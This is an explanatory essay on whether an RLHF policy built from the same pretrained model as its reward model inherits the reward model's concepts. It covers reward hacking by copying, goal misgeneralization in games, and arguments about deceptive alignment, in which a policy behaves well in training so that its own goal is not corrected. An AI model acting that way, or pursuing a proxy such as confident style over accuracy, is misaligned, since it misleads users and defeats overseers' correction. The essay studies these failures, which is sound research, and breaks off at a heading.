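# Whether a policy inherits the concepts of the pretrained model that rewards it

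## How reward models and policies are built from one pretrained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on tasks where people can recognize a good answer but cannot write down a rule for one. Developers first train a network, the *reward model*, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train a second network, the *policy*, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The policy is the model that users talk to. Both networks commonly start from the same pretrained language model, so each begins its training with whatever that model learned about accuracy, tone or working code.

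This common origin bears on a long-standing concern in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. A reward model can represent the right thing while the policy it trains learns to pursue something else that earned the same reward. For example, if designers want accuracy (the *intended concept*) and a confident tone accompanies it throughout training, the policy may learn to pursue the tone (a *proxy*) instead. When the policy and the reward model descend from one pretrained model, the policy probably already represents accuracy, and training would only have to connect its behaviour to that concept. Whether training does so depends on how developers build and train the two networks.

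### From pretraining to a reward model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, an optimization algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the model assigns a high probability to each next token in a very large body of text. DeepSeek pretrained the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens.

The network is a stack of layers. Each layer turns a list of numbers for every token into a new list, and the last layer, the language-modeling head, converts the final list (the hidden state) into probabilities for the next token. Everything below that head is the *backbone*. A *feature* is a property of the text that the backbone's numbers encode in a form later layers can use. Nobody specifies the features in advance, and they form because they help predict text. For instance, a feature for whether a film review is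 favourable helps a good deal in predicting the rest of the review.

In the standard pipeline, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lays it out, developers next fine-tune the pretrained model on example answers of good quality. This is supervised fine-tuning, and its product usually supplies the starting weights for the reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) and *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) both describe that as the typical choice. The conversion is simple. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) the language-modeling head comes off and a single linear layer takes its place, so that the network outputs one number instead of a probability for every token:

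$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $h(x,y)$ the hidden state at the answer's last token, and $w$ and $b$ the weights of the new layer, the scoring head. If a direction in the backbone's hidden state already varies with accuracy, the head can learn to use it. Training normally adjusts the backbone too, so the features themselves can also change.

The data are comparisons. A person sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise choice, turns a difference in scores into a probability that the person picks $y_1$ over $y_2$:

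$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice people actually made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

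The reward model's loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) adds that the constant may differ from prompt to prompt. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and teams set the zero point by convention.

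Surprisingly little preference data can be enough to fine-tune a pretrained model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue stories in a positive, happy way. With 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred its text to the untuned model's 88% of the time, and 20,000 comparisons did no better. Five thousand comparisons are hardly enough to teach a network what happiness in prose looks like, so the training more plausibly changed which of its existing features it used. Summarization was harder, and the team used up to 60,000 labels for it.

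Developers can also get scores from a language model without a scoring head, by prompting it with instructions, a question and two answers, and asking for a verdict. A *judge* is any model that scores a policy's outputs, whether through a trained head or by prompting alone. A *grader* is anything that scores them, including judges, test suites and people. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rewarding mathematics and programming answers by checking the final answer or running test cases, and using a learned reward model only for questions that such rules cannot settle.

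### Training the policy against the scores

The policy too starts as a copy of the supervised model. In each round it receives prompts and writes answers, and the reward model scores them. An optimizer then changes the policy's weights, in proportion to

$$A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$, the gradient is the direction in weight space that makes $y$ likelier, and $A$, the advantage, measures how much better than average the answer scored. Answers with positive $A$ become more probable and the rest less so.

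Left alone, this process tends to drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the full objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) \; - \; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

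with $D$ the distribution of training prompts and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for it. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model learned its job. For Ziegler's story continuations the penalty was also part of the task, since labelers judged only style and coherence had to come from somewhere.

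The objective has an exact solution. Write $\beta = 1/\lambda$, so that a large $\beta$ means a weak penalty. (Much of the literature, including the three papers just cited that use such a penalty, writes $\beta$ for the penalty weight itself.) The best possible policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. To see why, substitute this expression back into the objective for a single prompt. The terms collect into

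$$\lambda \log Z(x) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

and only the KL term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum lies at $\pi = \pi^*$. Any constant that shifts all the scores for one prompt cancels in $Z(x)$, which is why the missing zero point of the Bradley-Terry scores does no harm.

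The ideal policy is the starting model reweighted by exponentiated reward, which can change relative probabilities by large factors. For news summaries, Ziegler and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, which makes $\beta$ 10, and scaled the reward to have a standard deviation of 1 over the starting model's samples. At the optimum, if one answer scores one standard deviation above another, its relative probability is multiplied by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An answer mistakenly scored one standard deviation too high gets the same boost.

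A trained policy can differ from the optimum that the formula describes, so the formula does not prove that the policy inherits the reward model's judgments. The formula holds for every prompt $x$, and a policy that matched it everywhere would favour the answers that the reward model scores highly. But the objective averages only over prompts from $D$ and does not constrain the policy on others. Training uses a finite sample of prompts and, for each, only the answers that the policy happens to write. Because one set of weights produces all the answers, these updates also change behaviour on other prompts, but the reward model's scores on those other prompts are not used to compute the change. Even on the training distribution, the policy can be some way from the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum directly for a small model with a known reward function and found a significant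 gap after two million sampled continuations, the number used in their main experiments. Longer training largely closed the gap.

Developers usually run the pipeline more than once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes production practice as a cycle in which teams keep revising the preference data, prompts and reward models. Each cycle adds some previously unseen prompts to the training data.

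### What the reward model and the policy share

"Built from the same model" covers several arrangements, and they differ in how much the two networks really have in common.

In the oldest arrangement, the reward model and the policy are two copies of one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) that developers train separately. Ziegler and colleagues started both from a single GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. Each time they gathered fresh labels during training, they rebuilt the reward model from the original GPT-2 rather than from the current policy, and gave it a new random head. Stiennon and colleagues started both from a supervised summarization model, at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and kept the reward model and policy the same size. DeepSeek still did much the same in 2024, when it trained the reward model for DeepSeek-V3 from that model's supervised checkpoints. Such a pair shares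 a backbone in the sense that both models start from the same weights, but the copies change independently from the first update onward, and nothing keeps the accuracy feature in one aligned with the accuracy feature in the other.

In other cases, the reward model comes from the same family as the policy but differs in size, usually to save computation. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used a reward model of 6 billion parameters to train a policy of 175 billion. *RRC* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and built reward models from both that same checkpoint and a 3-billion-parameter model in the same family. Models of different sizes cannot be copies of one set of weights. They may have learned many of the same concepts from similar text, but they need not store them in the same way, so an argument that relies on the two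 models having the same features applies only loosely. The argument may not apply at all to ready-made reward models. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the training that follows pretraining, used one built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. How closely a ready-made reward model is related to the policy depends on which base model the policy's developer chose.

The policy and the reward model are most closely tied when they share one set of weights. DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, does this for tasks that are hard to check automatically. In place of a scalar reward model, the policy itself evaluates answers against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and answering together. DeepSeek reports robust scoring from only a small set of human annotations. Shortly before, such "generative" reward models, which write out an assessment before giving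 a score, had a weaker record. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* finds that they generally trail conventional ones on reward-model benchmarks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a failed attempt to make one from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, after which the team switched to a model already trained to reason before answering. The team's conventional reward model, which added a scoring layer to the same Llama model, worked. Practice in 2026 is mixed, as *Rufus-Air* relies on a scalar reward model and *RRC* compares both kinds.

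A last possibility is to freeze one encoder and feed its output to both a scoring head and a separate text generator. None of the systems above works this way, but it is a useful limiting case because both parts would receive identical features that neither could change. They would still process those features with separate weights, trained on comparisons in the scoring head and on rewards in the generator.

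### Wrong rewards and wrong goals

A policy can pursue the wrong goal for two different reasons, and a pretrained model shared with the reward model is relevant to only one of them.

In *outer misspecification*, the reward itself is wrong. Ziegler's summarizers are an early example. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none to penalize copying, and some seem to have checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The policy learned to copy whole sentences, and did so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on the Reddit posts. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) conceded that the labelers' preferences "did not always match our own". The policy matched the reward well enough, but the reward differed from what the researchers wanted, so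 a policy that inherited the reward model's concept perfectly would have copied just as much.

In *goal misgeneralization*, a policy trained with correct rewards still learns an unintended goal, which it then pursues competently in new situations. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert agent always took the correct route, so following it earned full reward. After training, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, and the agent kept following it despite receiving negative rewards. The agent could observe these rewards, but they no longer changed its weights because training had ended. Agents trained on CoinRun, a simple platform game, have failed in a similar way.

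*What is inner alignment?* gives a closely related definition. A policy that does well across many tasks has to form some internal representation of the reward, and it is misaligned if that representation doesn't match the desired reward on the tasks it meets after training. The post proposes retraining the policy on the new tasks, using a reward that developers trust there. That would work in the sphere game, but somebody has to notice early enough that the tasks have changed, since in high-stakes settings the post calls for safe exploration until the policy is updated.

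### An invented example: accuracy or style

In a made-up case, simpler than any real one, a company trains a policy to answer factual questions. The reward model gives 1.0 to every accurate answer and 0 to every inaccurate one, on any question. With the training prompts used, every accurate answer also happens to sound confident and cite a source, while every inaccurate answer sounds hesitant and cites nothing.

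This training might produce a policy that selects answers for accuracy or one that selects them for confident, well-sourced style. Suppose both write the same answers on the training prompts and score 1.0 every time. The objective can't distinguish them, because their average rewards and KL penalties are equal. Group relative policy optimization, the algorithm in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, calculates the advantage of an answer as its reward minus the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, divided by the group's standard deviation. When every answer in the group scores 1.0, that difference is zero, so the reward has no effect on the update. Which policy the company gets therefore depends on the starting weights and on the path that optimization took before the scores reached 1.0.

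After release, a user asks a medical question that the evidence does not settle. The accuracy-seeking policy gives the accurate answer, which is hesitant and has no single source to cite. The style-seeking policy gives a false answer that sounds confident and cites a reference. If the reward model were run on these answers, it would score the first 1.0 and the second 0.

But the policy isn't updated, because developers don't ordinarily run the reward model on users' questions. Even when they run it on prompts outside the training set, they may not train on the scores. *Rufus-Air*, for example, reports reward-model scores on held-out prompts every five steps to measure progress. A low score may lead the developers to add similar prompts to the training set, but it doesn't change the policy by itself. The reward model can therefore judge answers to the medical question well while the policy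 continues to answer it badly indefinitely.

### Three meanings of "inherit"

Both policies in the example came from the same pretrained model as their reward model, and in some sense both inherited its concept of accuracy. "Inherited" can mean at least three things.

Inheriting the concept of accuracy can mean that the policy *has* the concept, in that its internal states distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones. The style-seeking policy's states may well do this. It could represent the medical answer as false and still write it, because its choice of words depends on other features. This kind of inheritance is likely when the policy and the reward model start from the same pretrained model, provided that training has not erased the feature.

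Inheritance can mean that the policy's *implied rankings* agree with the reward model's. Solving the closed-form optimum for the reward gives each answer a score, called the implicit reward, based on how much training raised its probability. A policy can agree with the reward model in this sense and still behave badly. Suppose the starting model gave the false medical answer 90% of the time and the accurate one 1% of the time, and training changed these figures to 60% and 5%. Training raised the accurate answer's probability fivefold and cut the false one's by a third, so the implied ranking puts the accurate answer first, as the reward model does, but the policy still gives the false answer twelve times as often as the accurate one.

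Inheriting the concept of accuracy can also mean that the policy *acts on* it, choosing answers because they are accurate even when a less accurate answer has better style. Only this meaning rules out the possibility that a good reward model produced a policy with some other goal. It is also the hardest of the three to establish. A classifier trained on the policy's internal states can detect a concept, and probabilities before and after training are enough to compute an implied ranking. To show that a policy acts on accuracy, a researcher needs prompts for which the most accurate answer differs from the one that scores best on proxies for accuracy, and preferably a way to alter the policy's internal representation of accuracy and see whether the answer changes.

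## The case that a shared backbone gives the policy the intended goal

On the optimistic view, the reward model learned to score accuracy by drawing on a feature it already had from pretraining, and a policy with the same starting weights should find the same shortcut. In its strongest form the argument has five premises:

1. Pretraining gives the network a usable feature for the intended concept before anyone trains it toward a goal.
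2. Fine-tuning reuses existing features where it can, because that takes a smaller change to the weights than building new ones.
3. The reward model's score is a simple readout of the feature for the intended concept.
4. A policy that starts from the same weights has the same feature, and can connect its choice of words to it just as cheaply.
5. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, which discourages it from building some new feature to pursue instead.

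If all five hold, the policy acts on the intended concept. It should also keep doing so on unfamiliar prompts, because pretraining formed the feature on far more varied text than reward training contains.

None of the writers below sets out all five. Beren Millidge comes closest in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), which describes a reward model that is a small addition on top of the policy's own network. The others supply premises about pretrained models in general, and their arguments would be the same if the reward model came from an unrelated company. John Wentworth asks in *Alignment By Default* (2020) whether prediction alone produces a concept of human values that later training can use. David Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* (2023) that a model which understands its training goal before it pursues any goal will adopt the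 training goal. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute a common reason for expecting training to go wrong in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024).

### Whether pretraining forms the concept

In many neural networks, a single neuron, or one direction in the activity of a few neurons, responds to trees. By contrast, a simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain everything there is to know about trees, but it would be hard to pick the trees out of it. Wentworth's explanation is that a network lacks the capacity to track every molecule, so it keeps the summaries that help it predict things elsewhere. A tree's presence noticeably affects things far away, but the exact arrangement of cells in its trunk doesn't. He calls a concept a *natural abstraction* if it summarizes everything about some part of the world that is relevant far away, and if it stays much the same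 however one defines "far away". The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different learning systems, including people, learn the same natural abstractions.

Human values are a harder case than trees, because they are a property of people rather than objects themselves. Wentworth compares them to a tree's branching pattern, which is part of the information in the concept of a tree. He put the chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple internal representation of human values at about 70%. In the comments under the post, though, he was fairly confident that the things people care about, such as cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that the values themselves are. Accuracy is probably an easier case than human values as a whole, because so much writing is about whether somebody got something right.

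The network might instead have a feature for something that merely resembles the intended concept. One commenter on the post pointed out that human values occur alongside smiles, dopamine and presses of a reward button in training data, so a feature that seems to track values might track one of those. Similarly, a language model might represent what experts tend to write without separately representing what is true. The best reply is that pretraining text is varied enough for a model to learn these distinctions. It includes confident people being wrong and experts retracting claims, and a model that lumped truth together with confidence or expertise would predict that text worse. This argument works well for concepts that people argue about in writing, but less well for judgments that go beyond the text, such as whether a kind of plan nobody has described would turn out well.

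### Whether the reward model reads it out

The best evidence that fine-tuning can exploit existing knowledge comes from reward models. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a family of reward models called POLAR from InternLM2.5, a pretrained language model. Before using any human preferences, they gave it a second round of pretraining on a task that needs no labels. Given a prompt and a reference answer written by one language model, it had to score another answer from that model above an answer from a different one. They then fine-tuned it on about 150,000 examples in which people had ranked three answers to a prompt.

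In the main test, the scorer received the best of three answers as a reference and had to pick the better of the other two, so guessing would give 50%. The 1.8-billion-parameter version averaged 66.3% before fine-tuning on human rankings and 74.0% afterward. Its score rose from 64.5% to 85.5% on creative writing but fell from 92.3% to 69.2% on reasoning, though the reasoning percentages could come from as few as 13 questions. Dou and colleagues consider the average before fine-tuning too low to be meaningful, but a conventional reward model about eleven times the size scored only 66.7%. The fine-tuning took under ten GPU-hours, compared with about 18,000 for the label-free stage.

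As with Ziegler's story comparisons, there was so little training that it more plausibly changed which of the network's existing features determined the score than taught it a new concept. But this result is about the reward model and doesn't show which features a policy acts on.

The policies that POLAR trained don't settle that either. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, scores rose by 9.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 6.0 for each of two Qwen2.5 models, all from different developers than the reward model. InternLM3-8B, the only policy from the same developer, gained 6.7. So a reward model can be useful without sharing the policy's origin, and sharing it brought no obvious benefit. The comparison is rough because the policies started from different levels. Benchmark gains also don't show whether a policy pursues the intended concept or a good proxy.

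Millidge also argues that the readout is simple, meaning that the value of an outcome is a simple function of what the backbone already represents. His evidence is that reward models often consist of a linear layer or small network (the head) on top of a much larger backbone, and that they work well even though developers don't put serious effort into training them. However, developers usually train the backbone along with the head, so training may have reshaped the backbone until a simple head was enough. Reward models can work after only a little training, which partly answers this objection.

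A simple readout can still track the wrong thing. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading open-weight reward models and found that they differ along several dimensions of human value, depending on the pretrained model underneath. We would expect this if fine-tuning reuses existing features, but it also means that the scores reflect leanings from pretraining that no labeler asked for.

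### Why the smallest change can favour a proxy

Suppose a backbone encodes accuracy as $a$ and confident style as $s$, each either $+1$ or $-1$, with strengths $k_a$ and $k_s$. A head with weights $w_a$ and $w_s$ gives an answer the score

$$w_a k_a\, a + w_s k_s\, s.$$

If $a = s$ for every training answer, and the score is supposed to equal $a$, then any weights with $w_a k_a + w_s k_s = 1$ fit perfectly. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, reaches the smallest weights that fit. These give accuracy the following share of the score:

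$$w_a k_a = \frac{k_a^2}{k_a^2 + k_s^2}$$

When the backbone encodes style twice as strongly as accuracy, accuracy gets one fifth of the weight in the head's score. An accurate but hesitant answer then scores $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, while a confident false one scores $+0.6$. The head scores the false answer higher even though it has reused existing features, as expected under the argument.

Adding accurate but hesitant answers ($a = 1$, $s = -1$) with a target score of 1 fixes this, because the only weights that then fit all the data have $w_s = 0$. In this simplified case, the ease of reusing pretrained concepts leads reliably to the intended concept when the training data separate it from the proxy. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how strongly pretraining encoded the intended concept and the proxy.

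Belrose and Pope reject the argument that a policy will by default learn the wrong goal because far more goals than the intended one would earn the same reward. They reply that the same reasoning would also rule out ordinary machine learning. In one of their examples, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 problems gets most of the others wrong, yet the network generalized. In another, researchers deliberately trained classifiers to fit the training data and fail on everything else. Normal training found a solution that got 98.5% of test cases right, even though these bad solutions lay close to it in the space of possible weights.

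So training doesn't pick at random among the solutions that fit, and the number of bad goals is a poor guide to how likely training is to produce one. But the test cases in both examples were of the same kind as the training cases, so a policy that learned style instead of accuracy would pass too. Belrose and Pope cite other work in which training performance predicted performance on fairly different data, but they leave open which of a model's learned patterns gain influence in unfamiliar situations.

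### Whether the policy takes the same shortcut

The main argument about the policy itself comes from Wheaton, who expects it to understand what its trainers want before it acquires a goal of its own. The reverse order would risk deceptive alignment, in which a policy with some other goal behaves well during training so that training won't change that goal. Wheaton argues that pretraining produces concepts such as following directions and respecting ethical constraints, but no long-term goals, so fine-tuning only has to direct the policy's behaviour at concepts it already has. If the policy's understanding is slightly off, its mistakes lower its reward. Training then corrects the concept and the goal together, since the policy has no separate goal to protect.

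This depends on what Wheaton calls differential adversarial examples, which are training cases where pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a proxy lead to different behaviour. They serve the same purpose as the accurate but hesitant answers in the calculation above. Wheaton finds it hard to imagine a proxy that would match "follow directions, within ethical limits" across a diverse training set, and regards the known cases of perfect proxies as artificial. This view is reasonable for such a broad goal but less reassuring for narrower parts of it, since a confident tone could easily accompany accuracy across thousands of factual questions. The estimate of under 1% covers only deceptive alignment, not a policy that has learned the wrong thing without deception.

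The reward model and the policy may also be trained on different separating examples. Labelers might have rejected plenty of confident false answers, so that the reward model learned to ignore style, while the policy's prompts rarely led it to write such answers. The two networks would then learn different things even though they had the same features and could use them equally easily. One defence of the fourth premise is that the policy writes many answers during training, and the reward model gives a low score to any that are confident and false, which teaches the policy the distinction. How much the policy learns this way depends on how often it writes such answers during training.

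Wentworth is more doubtful than Wheaton that a learner with a concept of human values will use it. Human feedback is always an imperfect proxy for those values. He imagines feedback so noisy that human values fit it about as well as an exact model of the feedback process would. A learner that already has a model of human values could then score well by using it, and might never discover that modelling the feedback process scores slightly higher. The feedback has to be accurate enough to pick out human values but noisy enough that the learner doesn't pick up the quirks of the feedback process, and he allows that there may be no such level of noise. He puts the chance of this working at 10–20% if the learner has the concept, and at about 10% overall.

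Sharing a backbone with the reward model may make that window narrower. Suppose the reward model's score is four parts accuracy and one part style. A policy that starts from the same weights has both features, so it can match the mixture about as easily as accuracy alone, and the mixture earns more reward. In that case the policy inherits the reward model's concept, including its flaws.

The usual objection to all these arguments is that knowing what people want is different from wanting it. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth that a policy could learn the intended concept perfectly as part of its picture of the world without making it an objective. Wentworth mostly agreed. An earlier essay by Pope and Belrose, *AI is easy to control*, drew the same objection. They answered that human values are both easy for a network to learn and easy to connect to its decisions,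 so an AI would become aligned before it was capable enough to be dangerous. Their critic was unpersuaded because their examples showed models judging actions rather than caring about them.

A better reply is that a pretrained language model's features already affect what it writes. They formed because they help predict the next word, and, as Steven Byrnes notes in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), a model fresh from pretraining outputs the text it expects, with no clear line between expecting a word and wanting it. If a prompt suggests a careful reference work, for example, the model's representation of what is accurate already shapes the continuation. Reward training would then only have to strengthen an existing connection. Byrnes doesn't expect the most powerful future systems to resemble language models, and says the essay's claims don't apply to systems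 that are trained differently. The reply is also weaker the more a model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an early experiment that added a stage of training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI. The documents affected behaviour in tests close to that training. In more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned AI. This suggests that learning the right concepts from text may not be enough to guide behaviour. It is weaker evidence against the shared-backbone argument, which relies on a reward to connect the concept to behaviour.

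Millidge thinks values come almost automatically with pretraining, but he says he doesn't fully understand how training instills them in the part of an agent that acts from learned habit rather than explicit planning. Several of his reasons for optimism apply better to reward models than to policies. He argues that judging is easier than producing, and that a reward model can safely give a low score to anything it is uncertain about, whereas a policy has to find something good to do. His essay grew out of a remark in a paper on RLHF that reward models usually generalize better than policies. If they do, the policy isn't learning some of what the reward model gets right on new prompts.

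The idea of pointing a policy at a concept may also be too simple. It suggests that the policy stores its goal in one place, where a single change would redirect everything it does. Belrose and Pope think networks instead learn many habits that apply in different contexts, and that "goal" is a label people put on the resulting behaviour. If so, acting on accuracy takes many connections between that concept and the policy's behaviour. Even if each connection is easy to make, training might make them for history questions but not for medical ones.

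### What the KL penalty and the optimum add

The KL penalty depends only on the probabilities the policy gives to answers on training prompts. It doesn't measure changes to weights or features, so two policies that give answers the same probabilities for different reasons get the same penalty. A policy also doesn't need a new feature to pursue a proxy such as confident style, because the starting model already has one. The fifth premise is therefore the weakest of the five as it stands.

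The penalty does help against strange answers that score well by mistake. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that generates many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the system might pick one that tells staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Millidge expects this kind of failure when nothing restrains the policy and it is much more capable than the reward model. If both started as copies of one pretrained model, they would at least begin equally capable.

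The ideal policy is the starting model reweighted by reward, but it doesn't follow that the trained policy must inherit the reward model's judgment. Dou and colleagues describe a reward model as encoding a map from the initial policy to the optimal one, but they add the important condition that training approximates this map "within the defined reward distribution".

Take the medical question from the invented example, with a reward of 1 for accurate answers and 0 for the rest, and a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.1. Then $\beta = 1/\lambda = 10$, and the optimal policy multiplies the accurate answer's relative probability by $e^{10}$. Suppose the starting model gives the accurate answer 1% of the time, a confident false one 90% of the time, and other false answers, all hesitant, otherwise. At the optimum the accurate answer's probability would be

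$$\frac{0.01\, e^{10}}{0.01\, e^{10} + 0.99} \approx 99.6\%.$$

Suppose a policy instead reweights the starting model by style in the same way, with 1 for confident answers and 0 for hesitant ones. It is identical to the optimal policy on the training prompts, where style and accuracy always go together, but on the medical question it gives the confident false answer more than 99.99% of the time. The formula describes a trained policy's behavior on that question only if training has also reached the optimum there. Developers can achieve this by training on the question itself. Otherwise it depends on how the policy generalizes, which the premises about features were supposed to establish.

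## The case that the policy still learns its own goal

The policy's training uses only the reward model's score, not the features the reward model computed to produce it. In each update, the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ comes entirely from the policy's own weights, and the advantage $A$ that multiplies it depends on the reward model only through its scores. This holds even for a judge that writes a long assessment before scoring, as long as training uses only the final score.

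Suppose a company replaces a reward model that detects accuracy with one that detects confident style, and the two give the same score to every answer the policy writes in training. With the same random seeds, training with either reward model would produce identical weights, so the resulting policy can't depend on which concept the reward model used. Training may involve hundreds of thousands of scores, but even that many can't distinguish two goals that would earn the same scores.

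In its strongest form, this case holds even if the reward model judges every answer to every possible question correctly and started from the same pretrained weights as the policy. Those weights give the policy a feature for accuracy, but also features for confidence, citations and technical vocabulary, because these helped to predict text too. If some of these other features accompany accuracy throughout training, a policy that relies on them instead earns full reward.

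### One backbone, two readouts

The earlier calculation showed how a scoring head can come to rely on style. A policy can do so even when the reward model on the same backbone ignores style completely.

Let the backbone again encode accuracy $a$ and style $s$ with strengths $k_a$ and $k_s$. The policy chooses between two answers to each prompt, using weights $u_a$ and $u_s$ that start at zero. Its log-odds of choosing the first answer are

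$$z = u_a k_a\,\Delta a + u_s k_s\,\Delta s,$$

where $\Delta a$ and $\Delta s$ are the differences in accuracy and style between the answers. In training, the first answer is accurate and confident and the second is neither, so $\Delta a = \Delta s = 2$. An accurate answer earns 1 and an inaccurate one 0, which makes the expected reward $\sigma(z)$. Its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \sigma(z)}{\partial u_a} = 2k_a\,\sigma'(z), \qquad \frac{\partial \sigma(z)}{\partial u_s} = 2k_s\,\sigma'(z).$$

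The reward affects both weights through the same factor, so the contributions of accuracy and style to $z$ grow in the ratio $k_a^2 : k_s^2$. If the backbone encodes style twice as strongly, style contributes four times as much as accuracy. When this policy picks the accurate answer 99% of the time in training, it picks an accurate but hesitant answer over a confident false one only about 6% of the time. The reward model, however, may give style no weight if its own training data separated style from accuracy. Real policies write answers token by token and adjust their features as they learn, so the percentages are only illustrative.

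*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves a more general result, which also covers proxies that are slightly imperfect in training. Suppose the return in each training situation lies between 0 and 1, and pursuing the proxy is a mistake in a fraction $\alpha$ of situations. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those situations, and so at most $\alpha$ on average. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average return, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may stop at that policy. For example, training that gets within 1% of the best return could miss the distinction between accuracy and style if only 0.5% of prompts reveal it. The theorem shows that this can happen, but by design it doesn't cover the learning tendencies that would make it likely or unlikely.

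A second theorem describes a remedy in which an adversary keeps choosing the situations where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return, and the policy trains on those. If the policy ends up within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for this harder objective, it stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under any mix of the available situations. The guarantee holds only if developers can train in the revealing situations and the reward is reliable there. A reward model that generalizes well would help make the reward reliable, but someone still has to find the prompts. In grid-world tests, current methods of this kind resisted misgeneralization better than standard training, but they also sometimes failed.

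### Early demonstrations in games

The first deliberate demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning came in 2022, when Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on simple video games with correct rewards (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). A program generated the levels, 100,000 in most experiments, so that agents had to learn general skills instead of memorizing routes.

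In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this problem, so a small share of examples that distinguish the coin from the end of the level can sometimes be enough to correct the learned goal.

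A maze experiment was less encouraging. The agent, a mouse, learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers also placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, so that going to the exact corner no longer guaranteed reward. The agent still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

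In another maze the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random position. At test time the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it picked the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is obviously wrong, since the training reward was consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape.

The last game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key to get the most reward. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that pursuing keys was easier to learn because the agent encountered keys more often than rewards.

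### Whether the actor and critic failed together

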